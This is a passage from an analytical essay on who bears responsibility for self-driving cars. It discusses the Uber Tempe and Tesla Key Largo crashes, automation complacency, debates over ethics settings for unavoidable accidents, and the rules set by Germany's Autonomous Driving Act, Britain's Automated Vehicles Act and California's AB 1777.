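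Arizona required very little of Uber. A governor's order of 1 March 2018 required companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare in writing that the cars met certain conditions. Companies with a person in the car had only to obey existing law. Uber filed no declaration because Vasquez or one of her colleagues was always on board. State officials relied on the operator as a safeguard without checking how the company chose, trained or supervised her. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but when the NTSB reported in November 2019, other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had. Pennsylvania had meanwhile asked companies testing above 25 mph to use a second operator or give a single operator enhanced training, although its permits were voluntary.

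The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The agency does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages.

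### Why supervisors stop watching

Uber's plan assumed that a person could watch a car drive itself for hours and respond within a second or two on the rare occasions it failed. Psychologists had doubted this for decades. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including watching the machine and rescuing it when it fails. She cited earlier vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot stay visually attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The operator also gets less practice at the skills she will need in an emergency.

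The NTSB reviewed later research that found "automation complacency" in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation accidents. The agency itself had found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. An operator who has to intervene every few minutes has a reason to keep watching, but Vasquez had completed the Tempe route 73 times with the system driving.

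Making the software more reliable can still make the car safer, even if the person supervising it becomes less attentive. Suppose a system fails once every 100 miles and its supervisor catches 95 per cent of the failures. One failure gets past her every 2,000 miles. If engineers improve the system so that it fails only once every 10,000 miles, she may become so inattentive that she catches only half of the failures. One then gets past her every 20,000 miles, which is a tenth as often as before, although the share she misses has risen from 5 to 50 per cent. An investigator who looks only at the crashes will find an inattentive human in nearly all of them.

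Complacency does not fully explain what Vasquez did, however. Her phone began streaming at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so the monotony of that evening's drive cannot have been the reason. The 73 earlier trips might have been, and the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, gave them as the explanation in a separate statement, calling the crash predictable and avoidable. But Bainbridge's argument is a much better excuse for a driver whose mind wanders after half an hour than for one who starts a television show before setting off.

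Employers and manufacturers can address both. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. These measures treat inattention as a normal hazard of the work, which seems right given the research. Most of the technology they required was available before Herzberg died.

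### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. In March 2019 that county's chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She returned Vasquez's case to Maricopa, where prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website.

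This looks like a clear example of a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone is the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that blaming the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. Her examples include the control-room staff at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The term applies when the operator had little control over what went wrong and blaming the operator shields others.

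Vasquez fits the first part badly. She had a simple duty, training in how to perform it, a clear view and enough time. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the court, according to Newsday. Vasquez knew that Uber prohibited phones and that people sometimes crossed that road on foot. Anyone who thinks drivers should answer for serious carelessness has reason to blame her, and the research on vigilance reduces her blame without removing it. Many of Uber's other operators may have done the same dull job properly. The company caught 18 operators with phones, but it had 254 in Tempe alone and checked too rarely for anyone to know what proportion used them.

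The second part of the diagnosis holds up much better. People other than Vasquez decided to switch off the Volvo's automatic braking, set the one-second delay, remove the second operator and leave the videos unwatched. They had time to think, and each decision made a lapse by the driver more likely to kill someone. Her lawyer told the judge that, with one person in the car, it was "not a question of if but when". The judge could take this into account when sentencing Vasquez, but he could not give Uber a share of the conviction.

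Vasquez's neglect explains why a court punished her, but not why it punished no one else. Elish's term fits the outcome in the sense that one person took nearly all the formal blame, but it would be misleading if it implied that she was innocent. Polk did not explain why she brought no charges against Uber, so it is not certain that blaming Vasquez shielded the company. Polk may have thought that Vasquez's conduct broke the link between Uber's decisions and the death, or she may have found no offence that covered a badly run test programme. Uber still faced some consequences, since it paid the family and closed its Tempe operation.

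### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving his 2019 Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, as Electrek recounts. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and severely injuring him. Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians, according to Quimbee's summary of *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*.

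Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was still the driver. He was also pressing the accelerator, which Tesla's supporters say overrode the car's safety features and made him the sole cause of the crash.

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court. They argued that the car was defective because it lacked three things:

- a restriction, based on location, that would have prevented McGee from using Autopilot on that road
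- a camera to check that he was watching the road
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

They also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately about Autopilot's limits and had promoted it in a way that encouraged too much trust. Tesla answered that the owner's manual and messages on the car's screen told drivers to pay attention. The company had defended itself by blaming the driver before. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. The Key Largo case was the first in which the victims were bystanders.

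Tesla's defence is close to Andreas Matthias's account of ordinary machines, in which the manual transfers responsibility from the manufacturer to the operator. A buyer who has read the manual can perhaps accept a risk to himself, but not on behalf of a woman standing beside a parked car, who never read it or agreed to the risk. A warning can still protect her if it makes the driver more careful, but the research on complacency gives reason to doubt that a message on a screen will do this for long.

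The product's name may further weaken the warnings. In its Tempe report, the NTSB wrote that names such as Autopilot, Nissan's ProPilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist can add to public confusion about how much a car can do by itself. This does not show that the name misled McGee, who presumably knew he should not search the floor while driving at 62 mph.

### How the jury divided the fault

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), citing Electrek. The jury assigned the rest to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

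The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Because Tesla bears 33 per cent of the fault, it owes $42.6 million of this in compensatory damages, $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury also set punitive damages of $200 million against Tesla alone, which make up more than four-fifths of what it has to pay.

In a motion filed on 29 August, Tesla (2025) asked the court to set the verdict aside. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026. She held that the evidence at trial "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla then appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026.

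Several of Tesla's supporters filed briefs in July. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the business federation filed with three trade associations, makes the most detailed argument on design. Florida law judges a product by the knowledge and technology available in the year it was made. The brief argues that in 2019 the three missing features were not customary, that ordinary buyers would not have expected them, and that braking for objects outside the lane could have caused cars to stop for phantom hazards and be hit from behind. It also argues that manufacturers need not warn of obvious dangers, and that a company that offers one new safety feature should not have to pay for omitting others.

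The point about phantom braking is partly persuasive, since Uber delayed its own emergency braking for much the same reason. The argument is less convincing for the other two features, because a manufacturer can have good reason to add a feature that is still uncommon. Uber's test cars in 2018 already allowed the driving system to engage only on mapped routes, so engineers knew how to impose such a limit, although this is easier for a test fleet on a few fixed routes than for a car sold nationwide. After a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in Florida in 2016, the NTSB asked six manufacturers, including Tesla, to develop better ways to detect when a driver was not engaged and alert him.

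The punitive award looks more vulnerable on appeal. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeal court to throw out the verdict or at least apply what they say is Florida's legal limit on punitive damages, three times the compensatory damages. Applying that limit to Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages would reduce the punitive award from $200 million to about $128 million. However, the existing award is only about one and a half times the victims' whole loss of $129 million.

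### An employee and a customer

| | Tempe, 2018 | Key Largo, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could give the car orders? | Vasquez, on routes that Uber had mapped | McGee |
| Who could stop it? | Vasquez, had she been watching; Uber's software detected Herzberg but did not brake in time | McGee, had he been watching; Autopilot detected the hazards but did not stop the car |
| Who set its limits? | Uber, with almost no conditions from Arizona | Tesla, which did not block Autopilot on that road |
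| Who answered afterwards? | Vasquez, with a conviction and probation; Uber settled and faced no charge | Tesla, with a $243 million judgment under appeal; McGee settled |

Both companies relied on a human to make up for what their software could not do, but they had different means of keeping that human attentive. Uber chose its operators, trained them for three weeks, paid them to watch the road and could dismiss them. Tesla could do none of this with a customer, who had paid for a system that made driving less work. It could only warn him and design the car to make inattention difficult. An employer that fails to supervise its staff properly and a manufacturer that omits a driver-monitoring camera have made similar mistakes. Vasquez's failure seems worse than McGee's in that watching was her only job and she looked away repeatedly for most of an hour, though his seems worse in that he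 was pressing the accelerator while he could not see the road.

The outcomes differed at least as much because of the kind of legal proceeding as because of the facts. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant committed an offence, and prosecutors decide who the defendants will be. The civil jury in Miami could divide responsibility by percentage, which is roughly what is needed when the answers to Sven Nyholm's questions about supervision implicate several people. But the jury did not supply a rule for weighing those answers, and it did not have to explain why it chose 33 per cent rather than 20 or 50.

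If the Tempe case had gone to a civil trial, Uber could have gained less than Tesla did by blaming the driver. An employer normally has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, so proving Vasquez's negligence would have helped the plaintiffs establish Uber's liability. A manufacturer is not liable for its customers' negligence in this way, so the plaintiffs in Florida had to show that the car or its warnings were defective. Because Uber settled and Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury weighed the disabled brakes and the missing second operator against Vasquez's use of her phone.

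Lawmakers may change how courts divide responsibility. Some laws relieve the person in the driver's seat of responsibility for how an automated car drives, which would remove the supervisor whom Tesla and Uber both relied on. In Florida, state senator Tom Leek proposed limiting the liability of companies that make advanced driver-assistance systems and allowing punitive damages against them only in certain circumstances. His bill failed in committee in March 2026, but he can reintroduce it next session, according to Ifeng.

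## Should the owner, the manufacturer or the legislature decide whom a car protects?

An attentive driver could probably have prevented both of those deaths. In other crashes a car might have no harmless option, and someone has to decide in advance what it will do.

The philosopher Jason Millar described the tunnel problem in *An ethical dilemma* (2014), an article on the website Robohub. An automated car is carrying one passenger along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. A child runs into the road, trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can drive on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill the passenger. The passenger has no time to give an order and nobody can stop the car, so the outcome depends on limits that someone set earlier. Millar asks who should set them.

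In the same month, the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, polled Robohub's readers on the problem. *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) reports that 64 per cent wanted the car to drive on and 36 per cent wanted it to swerve. When asked who should decide, 44 per cent chose the passenger, 33 per cent lawmakers and 12 per cent the manufacturer or designer.

These figures describe 113 people who chose to answer, 93 of them men, and the 12 per cent who chose manufacturers were about 14 people. Millar's article, which linked to the poll, argued against letting designers decide, so many respondents had probably just read one side of the case. The think tank's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014) gives their reasons, which are more useful than the percentages. Those who wanted the passenger to decide mostly appealed to the freedom to make one's own life-and-death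 decisions. One respondent who wanted the car to save its passenger wrote: "I bought the car. It should protect me." Supporters of lawmakers wanted impartiality, democratic legitimacy or the same behaviour from every car, while those who chose manufacturers mainly cited the manufacturers' expertise.

### The owner's choice

Millar thinks the passenger should decide. He sees the tunnel problem as an end-of-life decision for the passenger, and in medicine patients usually make those decisions themselves. A cancer patient can refuse chemotherapy even if her doctors recommend it. When a designer picks one outcome for every buyer, Millar calls this "paternalism by design". An elderly driver might always want to sacrifice herself for a child, while most people might prefer not to swerve. He accepts that designers cannot ask users about everything, so they would seek consent only for the most serious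 choices.

Millar's medical comparison is a good reason to let owners accept extra risk, but a poor reason to let them pass it to other people. A patient may refuse treatment even if she will die without it, but she may not take a stranger's kidney to save her life. The elderly driver's choice is like refusing treatment. A passenger who tells the car to drive on is also deciding about the child, who has had no say.

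Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose a dial that lets the passenger choose how the car behaves in an unavoidable accident. The car puts other people first in altruistic mode, puts its passengers first in egoistic mode, and gives every life the same weight in impartial mode. The passenger could change the setting when, for example, a child is on board.

Their main reason is legal. The law may excuse a driver who kills someone to save his own life in a danger he did not create. A programmer in an office faces no danger, so it is doubtful whether he could use this defence of necessity. If the passenger sets the dial, the person whose life is at stake makes the choice and may keep the defence, although he might still owe compensation.

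Real accidents involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous dial. The passenger gives his own life a weight between 0 and 1, and the other person's life gets the remainder. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and takes the course with the smaller result. Their examples work out as follows:

| Weight of passenger / other person | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Other person's risk if it drives on | Weighted risks | Car's choice |
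|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 against 0.35 | Swerve |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 against 0.36 | Swerve |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 against 0.28 | Drive on |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 against 0.05 | Drive on |

In the last row, the car kills someone for certain to spare its passenger a one-in-ten risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be lawful. They want each legal system to limit how selfish the setting can be. If the dial allowed an illegal setting, they would hold both the passenger and the manufacturer liable. They also expect insurers to charge selfish users more. The owner would therefore choose only from settings that lawmakers or courts had approved and the manufacturer had built.

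The weak point is the necessity defence, which covers people in immediate danger, whereas an owner can set the dial months before any accident. Contissa and colleagues think the defence may still apply because the owner foresaw the danger. But they also hold that by choosing in advance he loses a different excuse, that he merely let the car continue on its course. It is hard to see why choosing in advance should remove one excuse but not the other.

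### A rule for every car

Contissa and colleagues expect that if manufacturers chose the setting, competition would lead them to protect passengers, because passengers choose which car to buy or hire. Mercedes-Benz announced that it would design automated cars to put occupants first, according to *All things equal*, a 2025 study of vehicle experts' opinions.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that the law should impose a single setting on all cars that minimises total harm, even though this would sometimes sacrifice a car's own occupants. They think even purely selfish owners have reason to want such a law, because a free choice of settings leads to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had done so.

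Suppose that Anna and Ben each own an automated car. The invented figures below stand for their risks of dying in an unavoidable accident.

| | Ben's car minimises total harm | Ben's car protects Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's car minimises total harm** | Anna 2, Ben 2 | Anna 4, Ben 1 |
| **Anna's car protects Anna** | Anna 1, Ben 4 | Anna 3, Ben 3 |

If Ben's car minimises harm, Anna can cut her risk from 2 to 1 by choosing self-protection. If Ben's car protects Ben, she can cut it from 4 to 3. Self-protection is safer for her either way, and the same is true for Ben, so both choose it. Each then faces a risk of 3, when each would face 2 if both cars minimised harm, because choosing self-protection lowers a person's own risk by 1 but raises the other's by 2.

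A promise would not help much, because neither owner can see how the other's car is set, and on a real road each meets thousands of strangers. A law that removes the selfish option for both reduces each owner's risk from 3 to 2.

Gogoll and Müller give an example with three people and two cars. According to *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides on their paper, selfish settings lead to 1.5 expected deaths and the mandatory harm-minimising setting leads to 1. These figures follow if one car carries two people, the other carries one, and each car is equally likely to be the one that must choose. A selfish car kills whoever is in the other car, so one or two people die with equal probability. A harm-minimising car always spares the pair, so only one person dies. The mandatory setting therefore reduces the risk of death from a half to a third for someone equally likely to be in any of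 the three seats.

Someone who always drives alone would object, because in this example the rule raises her risk from a half to certainty while lowering the pair's to zero. The rule benefits everyone only if people switch often enough between driving alone and sharing a car. The argument works even less well for pedestrians, because a person without a car has no setting to give up in exchange. Two owners who never walk might agree to protect themselves at pedestrians' expense. Fairness, rather than the owners' self-interest, gives lawmakers good reason to forbid this, since pedestrians can vote but have no say in what car buyers choose.

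Minimising harm also does not settle the tunnel problem, in which one person dies whatever the car does. Contissa and colleagues note that an impartial car would need a presumption in favour of one side, or a random choice, to break the tie. A legislature would have to set that rule too. It could still let owners choose the altruistic setting, which adds no risk for other road users, although an owner with passengers would be choosing for them too.

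### Would people buy the cars?

A mandatory setting protects people only if they use the cars that have it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan investigated this in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) through six online surveys of United States residents, whom they recruited on Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each.

In the first survey, of 182 people, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice to save a single pedestrian, as in the tunnel case. Approving of the sacrifice did not make people want to buy a car that would make it. When respondents imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties was 19 on a scale of 1 to 100, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers.

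In the last of Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without government regulation and 21 with a rule that cars must minimise casualties. The researchers concluded that regulation might be necessary but could also lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of cars that are safer in other ways.

Suppose that automated cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year if everyone who wanted one bought one, and that a harm-minimising rule would prevent five more. The rule would then lead to more deaths than it prevented if it put off more than about one buyer in 200. This is a serious objection if people would act as their answers suggest. But nobody could buy such a car in 2015, and each question drew attention to the possibility that the car would kill its owner. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that opinion on such a new issue might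 change.

*Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,032 South Koreans chose between hypothetical cars that differed in price, annual accident probability, personalisation, who was responsible for accidents, and whether the car protected the driver or pedestrians. Whom the car protected had no significant effect on their choices overall. They preferred a lower probability of accidents and wanted manufacturers or software developers, rather than drivers, to be responsible. Buyers may therefore care more about who is liable after a crash, which Britain's Automated Vehicles Act and California's rules for driverless taxis address, than about whom the car protects.

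The two studies do not flatly contradict each other. The Koreans weighed the setting against four other features, as real buyers do, and were not responding to a government mandate. Men, city dwellers and people with lower incomes were more likely to favour cars that protect drivers, so the overall result may hide opposing preferences. Still, the Korean result weakens the prediction that a mandatory setting would deter buyers.

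The earlier finding about what people consider moral has held up better in surveys in which they must choose a victim. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles in the moral machine*, a 2025 laboratory study, 34 participants tended to sacrifice passengers before pedestrians and strongly preferred to save the larger number. But Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that the results depend heavily on whether people may refuse to choose. In a 2020 study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, the share who wanted to save people of high social status fell from 79.7 to 12.7 per cent once respondents could ask for equal treatment. Hölzer also reads the study's supplementary data as showing that 81.6 per cent preferred equal treatment even to saving more lives. A recent book reports the opposite, giving that figure as support for saving more lives. If Hölzer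 is right, lawmakers should not assume that the public wants cars to save the larger number.

### Germany's answer

According to Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Germany was the first country to regulate self-driving cars comprehensively. In its 2017 report, a government ethics commission rejected any weighing of victims by personal features such as age or sex. It also rejected offsetting one victim against another, although it thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It added that people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not.

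The Autonomous Driving Act, in force since July 2021, turned some of this into law. A car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements, which Hölzer gives in English:

- It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
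- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it does not weigh them further by personal characteristics.

In the tunnel, the Act would require the car to wreck itself if that would save the child without killing the passenger. It would also forbid favouring either of them because of age. If only one can survive, the Act does not specify which. An egoistic setting might be unlawful if being the car's passenger counts as a personal characteristic, but the three requirements do not settle that question. They also omit the commission's principle about people who did not create the risk.

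Kirchmair thinks this reluctance makes the Act a poor model for other countries. He argues that neither companies nor private individuals may make life-and-death decisions for others, except in emergencies such as a threat to their own lives. The state must decide, in his view, because the European Convention on Human Rights obliges it to take precautions against fatal dangers. This is a strong argument against leaving the decision to Mercedes-Benz or its customers, but it does not follow that the legislature must rank every possible victim, since it can also exercise its authority by banning such rankings.

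Hölzer wants cars to brake rather than swerve by default, because current systems cannot reliably detect age, sex or social status and sometimes miscount the people in front of them. A car that leaves its lane may also roll over or hit someone it had not detected. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping already comes close to this default. It allows an evasive manoeuvre only if it is at least as safe as braking for everyone, causes no collision with another road user, and does not force a car in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. Hölzer works for Mercedes-Benz, which would presumably find a braking rule easier to implement, but his points about sensors and uncertainty do not depend on his employer.

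*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory settings. But a car without an ethics setting still has to do something, and the obvious candidate is braking in its lane. That is not neutral, because if the car in the tunnel problem brakes but can't stop in time, it hits the child and spares the passenger.

### Speed and distance

Critics consider such dilemmas too artificial and too rare to guide law. Kirchmair replies that with millions of cars on the road, even extraordinary accidents will happen. That is true, but it does not show that they deserve much of a legislature's time. His better argument is that even when no death is certain, someone must decide in advance what probability of collision makes a manoeuvre unacceptable, and how to weigh that probability against the harm.

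Ordinary driving constantly involves decisions about whom to protect. Suppose the child falls 30 metres in front of the car, which begins to brake half a second later and slows by 8 metres per second every second. From 60 km/h it stops after about 26 metres, and nobody is hurt. From 80 km/h it is still travelling at about 50 km/h when it reaches her. The tunnel dilemma arises only because the car approached too fast to stop in time. The higher speed saved the passenger a little time and put the child in danger.

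A car's position in its lane also affects whom it protects. If it moves away from an oncoming lorry, it may pass closer to a cyclist. *All things equal* mentions a Google patent on how an automated car might position itself in its lane to reduce its own risk. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked nearly 11,000 people in eight countries how an automated car should position itself in such situations, and found strikingly similar preferences across cultures. Veljko Dubljević, a philosopher at North Carolina State University, says in AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make 'Moral' Decisions* that accidents often come from low-stakes decisions, such as whether to drive slightly too fast.

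Lawmakers have so far given manufacturers considerable discretion over whom a car protects. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that United Nations and European Union rules require the absence of "unreasonable" risk. Germany's ordinance on autonomous vehicles alternates between that standard and the absence of any risk, which no moving car can achieve. Where the rules do not define a reasonable risk, the manufacturer's engineers have to do so when they choose how fast the car approaches a blind bend and how much space it leaves a cyclist. A legislature could set limits on both without deciding whether a car should save its passenger or a child when it cannot save both.

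## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act and California's driverless taxis

Traffic law has long relied on a human driver whom the police can stop and a court can punish. Lawmakers in Britain and California have had to decide who takes on the driver's duties when a car drives itself. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides these duties among a company, the person in the driver's seat and, where nobody is in a position to drive, a licensed operator. California gives nearly all of them to the manufacturer.

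### Who replaces the driver in Britain

The British Act covers cars that can travel safely, legally and "autonomously" in specified places and conditions. A car travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is watching the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. This excludes the cars that crashed in Tempe and Key Largo, because they relied on a human to watch the road.

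Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring the car continues to meet this test. It can be the manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership between them, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The company must be of good repute and financially sound, and a public register will record its name. This partly answers Roos de Jong's objection that a car's software may come from several firms with no common management, because one company has agreed in advance to answer for how the car drives, even if several contributed to a fault.

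The "user-in-charge" is a person in the car who could take control but has let the car drive. She commits no offence through the way the car drives, for example if it runs a red light. For most other purposes the law still treats her as the driver. She must be sober and hold a licence, and she commits an offence if she lets the car drive itself when it is obviously in a dangerous state.

On journeys with no user-in-charge, such as those in driverless taxis, a licensed operator would be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems. Using a driverless vehicle without an authorised system and a licensed operator would be a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment if the vehicle killed someone.

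Authorised cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on how to apply this standard, the Department for Transport argues that it is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. When an earlier government proposed the standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it, some of them because they wanted a higher one.

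The department found no agreed definition of careful and competent driving, so its draft describes behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to the state of the road. An examiner can test this behaviour before a car goes on sale, whereas measuring how often the car kills people may take many millions of miles. But a car could pass the test and still make mistakes that no careful human would, and the department accepts that automated cars may bring different risks.

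### A journey that ends in a collision

Suppose Priya is reading a novel behind the wheel of an authorised car on a motorway. The car detects roadworks that it is not authorised to drive through and issues a "transition demand", a signal to take control within a set period, in this example ten seconds. Parliament did not specify the length of this period, but ministers must require one long enough for her to prepare and take over, during which the car continues to drive safely.

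Priya has fallen asleep and doesn't respond. When the ten seconds are up, the car must alert her again and deal safely with her failure to take over, perhaps by stopping. At some point it collides with a van. Whether a court could convict her of a driving offence depends on when and why this happened:

| Collision | Priya | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ten seconds are up | Immune | Faces sanctions if the car broke a traffic rule |
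| Afterwards, although the car responded to her silence as its authorisation required | No longer immune | May have met all its obligations |
| Afterwards, because the car did not deal safely with her silence | Immune | Faces sanctions for the failure |

Prosecutors would still have to prove an offence such as careless driving after Priya lost her immunity, and the Act does not attribute everything the car did to her. It has no special exception for someone who could not respond, so if a heart attack had left her unconscious, she would have to rely on ordinary criminal defences.

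Under the Automated Vehicles Act, a defendant must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. If she argues instead that the car failed to deal safely with her failure to respond, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt. In either case, the best evidence will probably be data that the company holds.

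The car's insurer would normally be the first to pay the people in the van. The law firm Shoosmiths explains that the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 confirmed insurers' role in compensating victims of automated vehicles. This earlier Act is already in force, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026). Victims do not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can try to recover the money from the company if the company was at fault.

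The transport secretary can suspend the car's authorisation without the company's agreement. One traffic infraction is sufficient grounds, and if she only suspects that grounds exist, she can suspend the authorisation while she investigates. A single authorisation can cover every car of a given type, so one suspension could stop thousands of owners from legally letting their cars drive themselves, though they could still drive them by hand. She can also fine the company and order it to change its cars or compensate road users.

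This division is fairer than calling Priya the driver throughout. But it still gives an important duty to someone the law has allowed to stop watching, and Lisanne Bainbridge's work on automation suggests that Priya may be slow to understand what is happening when she has to take over. Ten seconds might be plenty on an empty motorway but far too little if she wakes up among lorries. The rule's fairness therefore depends heavily on how long she is given to respond, which Parliament left to ministers to decide.

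### What ministers still have to decide

Priya's journey would not yet be legal. As of 12 June 2026, neither the Act's authorisation scheme nor the user-in-charge's immunity was in force. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

The transport secretary cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The consultation on ten draft principles ran from 17 June to 9 September 2026, according to Bourne (2026), a lawyer at Burges Salmon. The Department for Transport has left the safety of the handover to other rules and will consult separately on how authorisation will work. Ministers must also set the maximum fines and write the rules for licensing operators.

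Parliament kept less control over later changes. A revised statement takes effect after 40 days unless either House votes against it, so ministers could alter the principles without a debate in Parliament. They would still have to aim for the careful and competent standard, which only another Act could remove.

The part of the Act that lets ministers grant permits for automated passenger services, including services still on trial, has applied since 15 May 2026. For a taxi-like service, ministers need the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. If the authority does not reply within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented.

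The London Assembly Transport Committee published *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) in October, before any fully driverless passenger service had started in Europe. The committee wants the government to let Transport for London, which already licenses ordinary taxis, grant the permits. At present Transport for London has one opportunity to object and no say in whether companies may test their technology on the city's streets. The committee heard about hesitant cars, poor interaction with the emergency services and trial vehicles that wheelchair users could not board. These are largely local problems, and a city has a good claim to authority over them even if it lacks the expertise to judge the software.

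### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act, which also contains the rules on unavoidable accidents, requires a "technical supervisor" for each vehicle with nobody at the wheel. The supervisor must be a human being, whereas a British licensed operator can be a company.

The supervisor can switch off the autonomous system and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle could pass only by crossing a solid line, it must stop safely, suggest a way round and send the supervisor enough data to assess the suggestion. She may approve the manoeuvre only if it would not endanger anyone. She must also switch the system off when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, respond to its warnings about its condition, and contact the passengers if it has put itself into a safe state. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company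 that runs it, must make sure someone carries out these duties.

An investigator can therefore find out who approved a manoeuvre and what that person knew, which helps to meet the tracing condition for meaningful human control. The supervisor could also become a moral crumple zone, since she sees only what the vehicle sends her. German law reduces this danger by tying most of her duties to signals from the vehicle. She need not watch it continuously, and if it drives into a cyclist without signalling a problem, she has probably not broken any of these duties. Responsibility then has to fall on the keeper or the manufacturer, as it would in Britain.

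### Police notices for empty cars

In California, driverless taxis already carry paying passengers. Until the summer of 2026, police officers who pulled one over had nobody to ticket, so the taxis could break traffic rules without the consequences a human driver would face (Miami Herald, 2026).

California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, changed this from 1 July 2026. The text is in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024). An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which records the alleged violation, the time and place, and the licence plate. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours.

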